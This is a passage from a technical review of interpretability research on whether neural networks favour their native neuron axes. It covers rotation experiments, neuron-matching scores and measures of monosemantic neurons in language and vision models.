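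The best rotation beat the native basis in all 12 models on every target, usually by a wide margin, with the brain data as the exception. With all language-responsive voxels included, the scores in the first experiment were 0.037 for random rotations, 0.044 for the native basis and 0.057 for the best rotation. In the second experiment, they were 0.036, 0.047 and 0.067. In both, the native basis scored about a third of the way from random rotations to the best rotation.

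For a single linguistic target, a rotation only has to point one axis at the best linear predictor of that target. The ceiling is therefore close to the score of a linear probe, a simple classifier or regression that reads all the neurons at once, and the gap between the native score and the ceiling mostly shows that no single neuron does as well as such a probe. To check whether fitting a separate rotation to each task gave the rotations an unfair advantage over the native basis, which has to serve all the tasks, De Varda and colleagues fitted one rotation to all 16 tasks together. Its scores differed from those of the separate rotations by at most 0.015, so any such advantage was small for these tasks. But the 16 tasks contain only 23 targets, and a space of 768 or more dimensions can easily fit 23 nearly perpendicular directions. A rotation that had to serve as many features as there are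 neurons could do much worse, so the ceiling probably overstates how well any one basis could suit everything the model represents.

They also asked whether the features can be read from fewer neurons in the native basis. They scaled every neuron to the same variance, fitted a ridge regression (a linear regression that penalises large weights) from the activations to each target, and computed the kurtosis of the weights across neurons. The kurtosis was higher in the native basis than under random rotation in every model, so a few neurons carry an unusually large share of the weight. However, random rotation brings the kurtosis of almost any set of weights close to the Gaussian value, so a modest number of large weights is enough for the native basis to exceed it. The weights also come from a regression that the researchers fitted, so they do not show that the model's own later layers read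 from those few neurons.

Most of the gap develops during training. De Varda and colleagues tracked pairs of Pythia models with different random seeds through 29 checkpoints, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The average gap was 0.003 at initialisation, indistinguishable from zero, and 0.014 by the last checkpoint, with a confidence interval of 0.010 to 0.018. Most of the growth came after the first 30,000 of 143,000 steps. At every size except the smallest, the matching scores peaked early, dropped, and only partly recovered, while the gap slowly grew. The gap is therefore unlikely to be a by-product of the two networks becoming more alike overall.

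De Varda and colleagues averaged activations over the tokens of each sentence, but had to leave out the first token, and the last one if it was punctuation or a special marker. In most models, these tokens had activations orders of magnitude larger than the rest, which inflated the results. This could happen because the averages then depend on sentence length. For example, a neuron with an activation of 1,000 on the first token and near 0 elsewhere averages 100 in a sentence of ten tokens and 50 in one of twenty, so a similar neuron in another model will match it very well. Any study that averages over tokens needs the same precaution.

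Ordinary training already produces a small positive gap, even where the network applies no neuron-by-neuron activation function, so a gap of 0.02 in a network trained with an L1 penalty would not be evidence that the penalty had any effect. Adam is one possible cause of the gap. De Varda and colleagues suggest that a residual coordinate may inherit the tuning of the few MLP neurons that feed it most strongly, but nobody has tested this.

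### Soft matching and the vision networks

Because the matching score above lets several targets share one axis, a wide layer tends to look similar to any narrower layer it is compared with. *Soft Matching Distance* illustrates this with three networks. Networks X and Y have three neurons each and nothing in common, and network Z contains copies of all six. If each neuron in the smaller network is matched to its best partner in the larger one, X and Y both match Z perfectly, even though they do not match each other at all.

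Soft matching fixes this with a budget. With N_x neurons in one network and N_y in the other, the score is

s = max over P of Σ Pᵢⱼ corr(xᵢ, yⱼ)

where the entries of P are nonnegative, each row sums to 1/N_x and each column to 1/N_y. Every neuron in both networks must then find partners for its full share. In the example, X and Z score 0.5, because half of Z has no counterpart in X. When the widths are equal, soft matching reduces to the best one-to-one pairing. The problem does not undermine the gaps in de Varda and colleagues' study, since a rotation leaves both widths as they were, but it is a reason not to compare raw scores between pairs of different widths.

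*Soft Matching Distance* examined image classifiers with this score and the same partial rotations. For networks with different random seeds, the better match in the native axes mentioned earlier faded gradually as α rose, in both early and late layers. Similarity also fell between networks with different architectures (ResNet20, a small convolutional network, and VGG16) and between networks trained on different image sets. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, extended the comparison to several kinds of brain recordings and to networks trained on natural sensory stimuli. They found consistent axes between individuals, between networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. They also report that these axes need fewer active neurons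 and less downstream wiring. The full study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026.

According to de Varda and colleagues, the native basis in that work on vision and hearing comes much closer to the best rotation than it does in language models. They suggest that language may force a network to reuse the same neurons for many purposes. The type of layer could also explain the difference, because convolutional networks usually apply a ReLU or similar function to each neuron, while the residual stream of a language model has no such step. The comparison therefore changes both the type of data and the type of layer. Running the same analysis on the MLP neurons of language models would separate the two. It would also be more relevant to sparsity mechanisms, which usually act on neurons of that kind.

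### Can networks differ by a random rotation and still share axes?

A result in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) seems to contradict these findings. McCann compared nine copies of Pythia-70m trained from different random seeds and, for each pair, found the orthogonal matrix R that best maps one model's residual-stream activations onto the other's. A sparse autoencoder trained on one model reconstructed the other's activations badly, in most layers worse than predicting their mean. When the activations were first rotated by R, the same autoencoder explained 85 to 99% of their variance. So the two models' activations have much the same shape, but along different axes.

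McCann then concluded that R is indistinguishable from a uniformly random rotation. Its average distance from the identity matrix (the square root of the summed squared differences between entries) was 31.99, against an expected √(2 × 512) = 32.00. Its rotation angles also followed the distribution for random rotations. But de Varda and colleagues found a positive privilege gap between models at all five sizes of Pythia by the end of training, ranging from 0.009 to 0.017. If R were uniformly random, this gap should be zero, because a neuron in one model would have no counterpart in the other.

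Most of McCann's evidence does not bear on this. If two networks have exactly the same neurons in a different order, the matrix that maps one to the other is a permutation. A random permutation leaves one neuron in place on average, and its typical distance from the identity is √(2 × 512 − 2) = 31.97. Its angles are also spread almost evenly, and an autoencoder would transfer between these networks just as badly as under a random rotation. All three tests would therefore give the same results as for a random rotation, even though the two networks' axes match perfectly.

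McCann also measured the distance from R to the nearest permutation, which was 29.6. If c is the average cosine between paired axes, the squared distance is 2 × 512 × (1 − c), so c is about 0.14. If the neurons were identical, c would be 1. McCann attributes the 0.14 to chance, which is about right, because the largest of 512 random entries with a typical size of 0.044 is also around 0.14. So these models do not share most of their axes in any strong sense.

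A weak preference could easily go unnoticed, however. If the gap of roughly 0.015 in correlation corresponds to a similar increase in c, the distance would change by about 0.26, or less than 1%. Detecting that change requires knowing the chance value very precisely, and just allowing the pairing to flip a neuron's sign moves that value by 0.1 to 0.2. The two findings are therefore compatible. The axes of two Pythia models are nearly random relative to each other, but they match slightly better than random axes would. "Uniformly random" is a good approximation, but the tests are too coarse to show that it is exactly true.

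The average gap also doesn't show how the preference is distributed across neurons. A gap of about 0.015 could arise if ten of 512 neurons matched their partners better by 0.75 and the rest no better, or if every neuron matched better by 0.015. The first case would mean that a few axes are strongly privileged, like the outlier coordinates that raise kurtosis, and the second that all axes are slightly privileged. Reporting the gap for each neuron would distinguish the two cases.

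McCann also reports a puzzlingly high match between the autoencoders' dictionaries, the sets of directions they use to rebuild activations. Across seeds, the average best cosine between these directions was 0.91 to 0.93. If the models' bases differed by a random rotation, and the autoencoders had learned the same features in both, the best matches among some 4,000 directions would have a cosine of about 0.16. Perhaps the autoencoders started from the same random values and changed little during training. The estimate of R is unaffected because it comes directly from the activations, but the high match between dictionaries needs an explanation before anyone draws strong conclusions from it.

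### Sweeping a spotlight between two axes

A privilege gap summarizes a layer in one number. The Spotlight Resonance Method shows where the activations lie relative to the axes, one pair of axes at a time. Bird developed it from the rotating basis in an earlier test called Network Dissection.

1. Scale every activation vector to length 1.
2. Point a probe along the first axis and turn it through a full circle in the plane of the two axes.
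3. At each angle, count the share of activation vectors whose cosine with the probe is at least ε.
4. Repeat for every pair of axes and plot the counts against the angle.

Bird mostly sets ε to 0.9, so the cone extends about 26 degrees to each side of the probe. If activations cluster around the axes, the count peaks every 90 degrees. In the two-neuron example at perfect alignment, the cone contains about 49% of the nonzero activation vectors when it points along either axis, and under 3% when it points halfway between them. If the features rotate by 30 degrees, the peaks do too. The curve therefore shows both the direction and the amount of misalignment, which kurtosis cannot do.

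To check that the peaks are specific to particular axes, Bird ran the same sweep on one trained image autoencoder with three sets of directions: random ones, the neuron axes, and the directions along which the autoencoder's unusual activation function acts. Only the last set gave a clear oscillation. The neuron axes gave one small peak, which Bird attributes to coincidence or a few stray activations. The random directions are a good control for whether the method itself produces oscillations, but Bird used only one set, and it would take many to show how large a peak can arise by chance. Bird also ran the sweep on an untrained network, where the counts were very low throughout.

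The average curve can hide large differences between planes. In a network with 24 neurons, some planes captured around 90% of the test images at their peak and many captured almost none, so the activations clustered around some of the privileged directions but not others.

The choice of ε matters even more in layers with a sparsity mechanism. At 0.9, an activation vector counts as lying on an axis only if one neuron accounts for at least 81% of its squared length. If a top-k gate keeps eight neurons active at equal strength, the vector's cosine with each of their axes is 1/√8, or about 0.35. The spotlight would count none of these vectors, even if every neuron carried exactly one feature. It would count them with ε at about 0.3, so a flat curve in such a layer is hard to interpret until one has tried several values of ε.

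### A rotation test for what the layer computes

All of these measures use activations. *Spontaneous Kolmogorov-Arnold Geometry in Shallow MLPs* (Freedman and Mulligan, 2025) instead rotates the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each hidden neuron responds to a small change in each input. It computes the determinant of the part of the table for k hidden neurons and k inputs at a time, which is large when those neurons respond strongly and in different ways to those inputs. The random rotation ratio is the largest such determinant before rotation, divided by the average of the largest determinants found after each of 400 random rotations of the hidden neurons.

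With three inputs and seven hidden neurons, a perfectly aligned Jacobian gives ratios of 1.48, 1.80 and 2.61 for k = 1, 2 and 3. Jacobians filled with random numbers give ratios between 0.77 and 0.99, so the ratio expected by chance is not exactly 1 and depends on k and the distribution of the entries. Freedman and Mulligan therefore divide each trained network's ratio by its value before training. In networks with 4 to 32 hidden neurons, this normalized ratio stayed near 1 for single entries (k = 1) on every task. For k = 2 and 3, it was noticeably higher in networks trained on a difficult nonlinear function than in those trained on a linear function or on random numbers. Groups of neurons can therefore line up with groups of inputs in a way that no test of single entries would detect, though the evidence so far comes only from very small networks.

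## Rotating the network itself

Rotating recorded activations doesn't affect the network, because the next layer never receives the rotated values. The comparison can therefore show that the native axes are unusual, but not that the network depends on them. To test whether it does, researchers run or train the network in other axes. They have done this in three ways, listed here from mildest to most severe.

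1. Rotate the weights of a trained network and check whether the loss changes.
2. Build fixed random rotations into a network before training and check whether it learns as well.
3. Rotate a layer of a trained network, freeze it, and retrain the later layers to see whether they can recover.

### Rotating the weights of a trained transformer

An MLP layer in a transformer reads the residual stream x through one matrix, applies an activation function σ, and writes back through another matrix:

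F(x) = W_out σ(W_in x)

To move the stream to new axes with a rotation Q, replace W_in by W_in Qᵀ and W_out by Q W_out. The layer now receives Qx, and its output is

Q W_out σ(W_in QᵀQ x) = Q F(x)

Adding QF(x) to Qx gives Q(x + F(x)), which is the old sum in the new axes. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the rotation cancels before the activation function and returns after it. The MLP neurons therefore have exactly the same activations as before. The model's predictions also stay the same if every other matrix that reads from or writes to the stream is changed in the same way.

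The normalisation step can break this symmetry. RMSNorm divides a vector by a multiple of its length, which rotation doesn't change, while LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates and so treats one direction differently from the rest. *KroQuant* (2026) checked this by rotating random vectors with 64 coordinates, normalising them and rotating them back. The result differed from ordinary normalisation by at most 0.0000017 with RMSNorm, but by up to 0.92 with LayerNorm. Engineers can restore the symmetry by moving LayerNorm's mean subtraction and learned scales into the neighbouring matrices. *QuaRot* (2024) uses the symmetry to rotate language models, which removes outliers before their numbers are stored in 4 bits.

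In their 2023 study of the residual stream, Elhage and colleagues rotated a model in this way, using a version of RMSNorm with a single learned scale. The unrotated model had a test loss of about 3.02 nats (a unit of prediction error). Rotation increased the loss slightly on average, by much less than the loss varied between models trained from different random seeds.

The algebra guarantees this result, apart from rounding errors, so the experiment mainly tests the effect of rounding. One proposed explanation for the stream's outliers was that computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, which would make it useful to keep large features on separate coordinates. The tiny change in loss is good evidence against that explanation, at least when the trained model is running. The change is not evidence against a privileged basis, since the same kind of model had heavy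 tails in its native axes.

The same limitation applies to a layer with an L1 penalty and no activation function, where the next layer can undo any rotation. Checking only the outputs would show no dependence on the axes, even if the features aligned perfectly with individual neurons.

### Training with rotations built in

Two networks that compute the same function can still learn differently if the optimiser depends on the axes, so Elhage and colleagues also trained two models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. Singh (2026) found such a difference in learning with Adam in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*.

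In the shared-rotation model, every layer applies the same rotation when it reads from the stream and the reverse rotation when it writes back. All the layers compute in one set of axes, the computation basis, while the stream carries information between them in another. In the independent-rotations model, every read and every write has its own rotation, so no two layers share a basis. Neither design limits what the network can compute, because each rotation is next to a learned matrix that can compensate for it.

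Both models learned essentially as well as the baseline. Their losses differed slightly at the start but converged to within noise after about a billion tokens. Their kurtosis across neurons, which should be about 3 if features lie in random directions, differed greatly between the two places.

| Model | Kurtosis in the residual stream | Kurtosis in the computation basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | Far above 3 | The same, since the axes coincide |
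| Shared rotation | Almost exactly 3 | Similar to the baseline |
| Independent rotations | Almost exactly 3 | Slightly heavy tails, mostly in early layers |

In the baseline, the stream and the layers use the same axes, so one can't tell which produces the heavy tails. The shared rotation gives them different axes, and the tails appear only in the layers' axes. If storing or adding numbers in the stream had caused the alignment, the tails should have appeared in the stream's axes. Elhage and colleagues therefore conclude that the alignment comes mostly from the computation inside the layers. They also suggest that the layers produce the outliers together, each with only a small effect, because the tails nearly vanish when each layer has its own axes. They suspect that the Adam optimiser causes the alignment, and *From Attention to Activation* (2024) nearly eliminated such outliers by running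 an Adam-like optimiser in rotated axes.

Elhage and colleagues measured kurtosis "inside the layers" just before the first matrix of the MLP, so the figures describe the residual stream as input to the MLP. They did not rotate the MLP neurons, where a sparsity mechanism would usually act.

Moving the preferred axes of those neurons requires changing the activation function, as Bird did in the autoencoders described earlier. Bird measured the activations before applying the activation function, so the clustering around the new directions came from the earlier learned weights. Bird also trained using gradient descent with momentum and no regularisation, so the activation function was the only part of the set-up designed to favour those directions.

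### Freezing a rotated layer and retraining the rest

A harsher test is to rotate the values that enter a ReLU and let the later layers adapt. Godfrey and colleagues did this with a small convolutional network that had about 87% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They transformed one layer, froze the network up to that point and trained the rest for another 50 epochs (passes through the training data). A random rotation reduced accuracy far more than randomly reordering the neurons and rescaling them by positive factors, which the next layer can undo exactly. The drop in accuracy therefore does not come simply from scrambling a layer and freezing it.

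Brown and colleagues took a network of the same type, trained to 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and rotated the first layer's pre-activations (the values that enter its ReLU). They froze that layer and retrained all the later ones, then did the same for each following layer in turn. Retraining did not restore the original accuracy, and the error grew with each additional layer they rotated. The accumulating rotations could explain part of that growth, but rotating and freezing a single layer also raised the error, and the increase was larger for deeper layers.

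For comparison, they froze the same number of layers at random weights without training them at all. The errors were similar. This is a striking result, since the rotated layers had started from a trained network, but there is a simple reason to expect something like it. If W is the layer's weight matrix and O the rotation, the rotated layer has weights OW, and

(OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW

The rotation preserves how strongly the layer as a whole responds to each input direction, but it turns each neuron into a random mixture of the trained ones. In a wide layer, each rotated neuron's weights look like random Gaussian weights that tend to be larger along the input directions to which the trained layer responds most strongly. Preserving the layer's overall response seems to help little without the particular neurons that training produced.

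The rotation must come before the ReLU for this test to work. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) rotates the output of the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an older image classifier, after the ReLU and pooling, and retrains the remaining layers from new random weights. Retraining raised accuracy from 50.3% to 51.7% with the rotation and to 51.9% without it. The next layer begins with a matrix multiplication, so it can undo the rotation exactly.

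### Why many bases can work when random rotations fail

Brown and colleagues also found that independently trained networks are far from sharing one basis, which seems odd if the basis matters so much. They paired neurons across ResNet20 classifiers to maximize total covariance, and match quality hardly changed at widths up to 32 times the standard. At all but the narrowest widths, two untrained networks matched better than two trained ones.

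Earlier studies seemed to show more agreement, but apparently only because wide networks tolerate noise better. Those studies found that one can average the weights of two wide networks with little loss after reordering the neurons of one. Brown and colleagues found that averaging also gets easier with width without any reordering, even when one of the two networks is random.

The two findings are compatible because they involve different comparisons. The rotation test keeps what a layer has learned and rotates its axes at random. In independent training, each network's weights and axes develop together, so its basis can end up suited to its own weights. A great many such combinations may exist, even if almost every random rotation of any one of them fails. Consistent with this, when Brown and colleagues copied the first two blocks of an older network into a new one, froze them, and trained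 the rest from scratch, the new network's later neurons matched the older network's much better.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, proved when two networks must share axes. Suppose that a linear map plus a constant turns one network's pre-activations exactly into the other's, at two adjacent layers. A ReLU neuron bends the network's response at the point where its input crosses zero, and no such map can remove the bend. The two networks must therefore bend in the same places, which forces their neurons to match, up to order and scale. If the task cannot be solved to the required accuracy with fewer than m neurons that make such a difference, and the layer has d neurons, the matching share is at least

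m / d

A task that needs 300 neurons in a layer of 512 would force at least 59% of them to match. The guarantee is weak in a much wider layer. Real networks also satisfy the condition only approximately, so the theorem does not predict how well Brown and colleagues' networks should have matched. The theorem does explain why the same network can be so sensitive to rotation, since the axes have little freedom left once the content of two adjacent layers is fixed. Yamins and Nayebi find that the result also holds for the MLP and attention parts of a transformer but not for the residual stream, which agrees with the weight-rotation experiment.

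Neurons in separately trained networks can still partly correspond. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one classifier to the later layers of another through a connection that could only reorder and rescale neurons. When joined at any layer but one, the combined network came within 10 percentage points of the originals' accuracy. A connection that could mix neurons freely lost almost no accuracy, so the neurons do not match one to one.

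### Rewarding or punishing a match with another network's axes

Some workable bases may also be better than others. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) trained 180 networks on CIFAR-10. Of these, 100 used the AlexNet architecture and 80 used the small convolutional one that Brown and colleagues used. An extra loss term pushed one layer of each network either towards or away from the axes of the same layer in a reference network, as measured by soft matching. After 20 epochs, the networks pushed towards the reference axes were more accurate than those pushed away, for every layer tested (p < 0.0001 each), and the gap was wider in deeper layers.

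The conference abstract doesn't give the size of the gap. The reported statistics imply ten networks in each group, and with groups of that size, a p-value that low requires the averages to differ by at least 2.2 standard deviations. If the standard deviation between training runs were 0.3 percentage points, a gap of 0.7 points would be enough.

It is also unclear how much of the gap is due to the axes. Soft matching depends on both what the neurons represent and how the axes are oriented, so a network trained to differ from a good reference may lose useful features, while one trained to match it gets extra guidance from a network that has already learned the task. A better control would train networks to match a rotated copy of the reference, which contains the same information in different axes. If those networks did worse, the axes would be the likely reason.

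### Dependence on the axes without a single meaning

None of these tests can show that a neuron responds to only one feature. Suppose a layer has 512 neurons and a top-k gate that keeps the 8 largest activations, and on each input 8 neurons have the value 1 and the rest have 0. The gate leaves this vector unchanged. If the vector is randomly rotated before the gate, the 8 largest values account for only about 10% of its squared length on average, and the gate discards the rest. Without retraining, the network would almost certainly do much worse. But the 10% figure depends only on the activations, so it is the same whether each neuron responds to one feature or to five unrelated ones.

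Good performance after a rotation also doesn't show whether individual neurons are interpretable. When Zhou and colleagues rotated the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet, the number of distinct visual concepts that single units detected fell by 80%. The next layer could have undone the rotation exactly, leaving the network just as accurate with far fewer interpretable neurons.

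## Scoring neurons against known or labelled features

To distinguish a neuron that responds to one feature from one that responds to five, which they cannot do with kurtosis or rotation, researchers need a list of features to check each neuron against. The list is complete in a toy network because researchers invent the features themselves, but in a real network people have to label the features, and gaps in their list affect every score.

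### The r score in toy networks

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, trained small networks on 512 invented features, with about eight active on a typical input. A fixed random matrix squeezes the features into 64 numbers, and the network has to recover all 512 through one hidden layer. To score hidden neuron i, they switch on each feature j alone at strength 1 and record the neuron's activation hᵢ(Fⱼ). The score is

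rᵢ = maxⱼ hᵢ(Fⱼ) / (δ + Σⱼ max(0, hᵢ(Fⱼ)))

where δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A neuron that responds to one feature scores 1, and a neuron that responds equally to five scores 0.2.

Jermyn and colleagues generally call a neuron monosemantic if r is above 0.999. They describe the cut-off as arbitrary, but it is strict. A response of 0.0002 to each of the other 511 features would lower r from 1 to 0.91. Even so, in a model with 1,024 hidden neurons, the distribution of r had a sharp spike at 1.

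The spike is possible because a ReLU with a negative bias turns weak responses into exact zeros, and the monosemantic neurons did have moderately negative biases. The negative bias can also hide a neuron's sensitivity to a second feature when features are tested one at a time. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(s₁ + 0.3 s₂ − 0.3) outputs 0.7 for s₁ alone and 0 for s₂ alone, so r is 1, yet adding s₂ to s₁ raises its output from 0.7 to 1.

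Networks with very different distributions of r reached the same loss, so loss does not indicate how well features align with individual neurons. At the highest learning rate in one batch, 503 of the 512 features had a single monosemantic neuron, five had two, and the remaining four had neurons with r between 0.9 and 0.999. At low learning rates, many more neurons were polysemantic, but performance was the same. A high r also does not show that a sparsity penalty was used, since starting the biases at about −1 gave about as many monosemantic neurons as the best L1 penalty tested.

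An average of r would have hidden the band of about 65 highly polysemantic neurons that remained in even the most monosemantic networks. These neurons, roughly one per input dimension, mainly adjust the network's confidence in its output.

The two-neuron example shows a more basic problem with the formula.

| Angle | r of neuron 1 | r of neuron 2 | Either neuron, using absolute responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
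| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20° | 0.73 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 45° | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |

Neuron 2 responds to s₁ with −sin(t) and to s₂ with cos(t). The formula ignores the negative response, so neuron 2 scores 1 at every angle between 0 and 90 degrees, including 45, where it responds equally strongly to both features. Jermyn and colleagues ignore negative values because some activation functions give slightly negative outputs for inactive neurons. This makes no difference after a ReLU, which never outputs negative values. For a task in which features could be negative, they replaced hᵢ(Fⱼ) with hᵢ(Fⱼ) + hᵢ(−Fⱼ). That sum would be zero in the two-neuron example, which has no activation function, so absolute values would work better there.

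### Concentrated features and exclusive neurons

The r score measures whether a neuron represents few features. It does not measure whether a feature is spread over few neurons, and a layer can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. *Toy Models of Superposition* defines basis alignment as a property of features, while "monosemantic" describes neurons.

Research on disentangled representations has names for both. *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings with the F-Statistic Loss* (2018) calls a code modular if each dimension carries information about at most one factor, and compact if each factor involves only one or a few dimensions. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, use the terms disentanglement and completeness. They train a probe to predict K features from L neurons and let Rᵢⱼ be the importance of neuron i for feature j, scaled so that each feature's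 importances sum to 1. Dividing each neuron's importances by their total gives Pᵢⱼ. The two scores are then

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ (disentanglement of neuron i)

Cⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ Rᵢⱼ log_L Rᵢⱼ (completeness of feature j)

Dᵢ is 1 if neuron i matters for only one feature and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. Cⱼ is 1 if only one neuron matters for feature j and 0 if all neurons matter equally for it. Eastwood and colleagues prove that if every Dᵢ and Cⱼ is 1 and there are as many neurons as features (K = L), neurons and features match one to one.

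The table gives both scores for a few layers of 512 neurons, with absolute weights as importances and r computed from absolute responses.

| Layer | Completeness | Disentanglement | r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 512 features, one per neuron | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 512 features, two on each of 256 neurons, the rest unused | 1 | 0.89 | 0.5 |
| 256 features, each on two neurons of its own | 0.89 | 1 | 1 |
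| 512 features in random directions | about 0.05 | about 0.05 | about 0.01 |

The 0.89 in the second row may be misleading. Every active neuron there is polysemantic, but the score looks excellent because it compares two features with a worst case of 512 on a log scale. With long feature lists, r separates one feature from two far more clearly.

The two scores are always equal in the two-neuron example (0.16 at 20 degrees and 0 at 45), so the example cannot show how they differ. Eastwood and colleagues note that an evenly mixed code scores 0 on disentanglement even though a linear probe can recover everything in it.

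### How L1 pressure can put two features on one neuron

The second row of the table is close to what an L1 penalty can produce. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) shows that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. *Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report on the same research, analyses the mechanism in a small autoencoder with n features, m ≥ n hidden neurons and an L1 penalty of strength λ. The output is ReLU(WWᵀx), and row Wᵢ holds the weights from feature i to each hidden neuron.

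1. Training pulls the length of Wᵢ towards 1, which pushes each weight up in proportion to its size. The penalty pushes every nonzero weight towards zero with the same force.
2. Leaving constants aside, a weight therefore grows only if its absolute value exceeds λ/(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²). Smaller weights shrink to zero.
3. As the length of Wᵢ approaches 1, this threshold rises and removes larger and larger weights until one is left. The feature now sits on a single neuron, usually the one with the largest weight at the start.
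4. Because the starting weights are random, any two features favour the same neuron with probability 1/m.
5. If their weights there have the same sign, the features interfere and at least one gets pushed off. If the signs are opposite, both can stay. The neuron goes positive for one feature and negative for the other, and the output ReLU keeps them apart.

Half of the collisions have opposite signs, so the expected number of shared neurons is about

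n(n − 1)/2 × 1/(2m) ≈ n²/(4m)

For 256 features, the expected number of shared neurons is 64 in a layer of 256 neurons and 4 in a layer of 4,096. Experiments over this range followed the formula, and the factor of 1/4 was approximately right. The expected number falls below one only in layers with more than 16,000 neurons.

The penalty gives every feature a completeness of 1, as hoped, but it does not prevent features from sharing neurons. The original r score would not detect this sharing, because one of the two responses is negative. If r is computed from absolute responses, each shared neuron scores 0.5.

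The training data contained only one feature at a time. This matters because two features on the same neuron would cancel if they occurred together, and the network would lose both. A commenter on the report predicted that sharing would mostly disappear if features co-occurred often enough. The researchers agreed that the result depends on features occurring one at a time, but they consider this assumption fairly realistic because most unrelated features rarely occur together.

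*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites this work when it warns that a set of neuron labels cannot establish superposition. Establishing it requires a decoder that recovers more features than the layer has neurons.

### Distilling 8,192 sparse neurons into 1,024 dense ones

Tests on invented features don't show whether features learned from language behave the same way. Korznikov and colleagues instead used the neurons of their top-k language model as the known features. A language model could describe these neurons far better than those of the model's ungated counterpart. They trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons, with no gate, to reproduce the output of a sparse layer of 8,192. The dense copy was fairly faithful, with an error of about 8% on their normalised measure.

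To find which dense neurons correspond to a sparse neuron, they averaged each dense neuron's activation over the inputs on which the sparse neuron is active, then scaled these averages to sum to 1. They call the result the sparse neuron's mass, and about 80% of it lies on roughly 20 dense neurons. Each dense neuron, in turn, gets 80% of its mass from about 150 sparse neurons. For example, one dense neuron combines body parts, verbs that follow "they", words such as "again", and time expressions.

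Korznikov and colleagues interpret the asymmetry between 20 neurons per feature and 150 features per neuron as the expected signature of superposition. Most of this asymmetry follows from having more features than neurons. If each of 8,192 features uses 20 of 1,024 neurons, the average neuron must be used by 160 features, however they are arranged. The figure of 20 is more informative because it means that a feature occupies about 2% of the dense layer instead of spreading across all of it, and a random baseline did not show this structure. Even 20 may be too high, since up to seven other sparse neurons are active at the same time and their effects are included in the same average.

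A dense neuron's weight vectors resemble the mass-weighted average of its sparse neurons' vectors, with a typical cosine of 0.60 against 0.15 after shuffling. Sparse neurons that often fire together also map to more similar sets of dense neurons than those that rarely do. The dense layer is thus poorly aligned whether measured per sparse neuron or per dense neuron, but alignment is much worse per dense neuron.

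### Network Dissection

For ordinary networks, the features have to come from labelled data. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced Broden, a collection of images labelled with 1,197 visual concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark individual pixels. The method scores the units of a convolutional network, each of which produces an activation map over the image.

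1. For each unit, find the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all locations in the dataset.
2. Enlarge the activation map to the size of the image and keep the regions above the threshold. These form the unit's mask.
3. For each concept, divide the number of pixels in both the mask and the labelled region by the number in either, summed over the dataset. This is the intersection over union, or IoU.
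4. If the highest IoU for any concept exceeds 0.04, count the unit as a detector of that concept.
5. Count the distinct concepts that have at least one detector. This is the layer's number of unique detectors.

Because the masks are small, IoU can be low even when a unit matches a concept well. If a concept covers 5% of the pixels and a mask covers 0.5%, the highest possible IoU is 0.1. To reach the cut-off of 0.04, about 42% of the mask must lie on the concept, compared with 5% by chance. A detector is therefore far better than chance, but more than half of its strongest activations can fall on something else. The count also keeps only each unit's best label, even if the unit responds to several concepts. For example, one unit in GoogLeNet, another image classifier, responds to both horses and dogs. Bau and colleagues found that changing the cut-off changes the number of detectors but not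 the ranking of networks.

Bau and colleagues used the rotation experiment mentioned earlier to test whether units are easier to label than other directions. Rotation reduced the number of unique detectors by 80%. If readable concepts lay in most directions, the 256 rotated axes would have matched about as many concepts as the original units. With partial rotations, the number of unique detectors declined gradually.

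Crosley and Goo, in slides on *Network Dissection*, objected that this result depends on the particular rotation matrix. For instance, a 90-degree rotation that swaps two axes leaves the number of detectors unchanged, so they asked for repeated tests with means and standard deviations. They were right to ask for repeats, though such swaps are not a serious concern, because a uniformly random rotation of 256 units almost never comes close to one. Zhou and colleagues later repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects. The number of detectors dropped substantially in both, and more in the scene network, which had more to begin with.

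Crosley and Goo also looked for the main direction of variation in the activations for single concepts. One unit dominated this direction for birds, but no unit stood out for trains. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) learned a weighted combination of units for each concept, and similarly found that most concepts needed several units and that many units helped to encode several concepts. Network Dissection finds the best single match between a unit and a concept, so it can report many detectors even in a layer with both of these properties.

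Training choices can change the number of detectors with hardly any effect on accuracy. Zhou and colleagues found far fewer detectors in an AlexNet trained with batch normalisation, which standardises each unit's activations during training, than in one trained without it. Accuracy was 50.5% with batch normalisation and 50.0% without. They suspect that batch normalisation makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes as it learns.

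### Concept overlap in language models

Text has no pixels to label, so two studies from 2025 compare the neurons that are most active for different classes of text. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) takes the 30% of GPT-2 neurons that are most active for each class and measures how much these sets overlap. The sets for positive and negative film reviews in the IMDB dataset overlap by more than 60%, compared with about 30% for two random sets of that size. But a neuron that responds only to talk of films, or one that is strongly active on every text, would be in both sets without being polysemantic.

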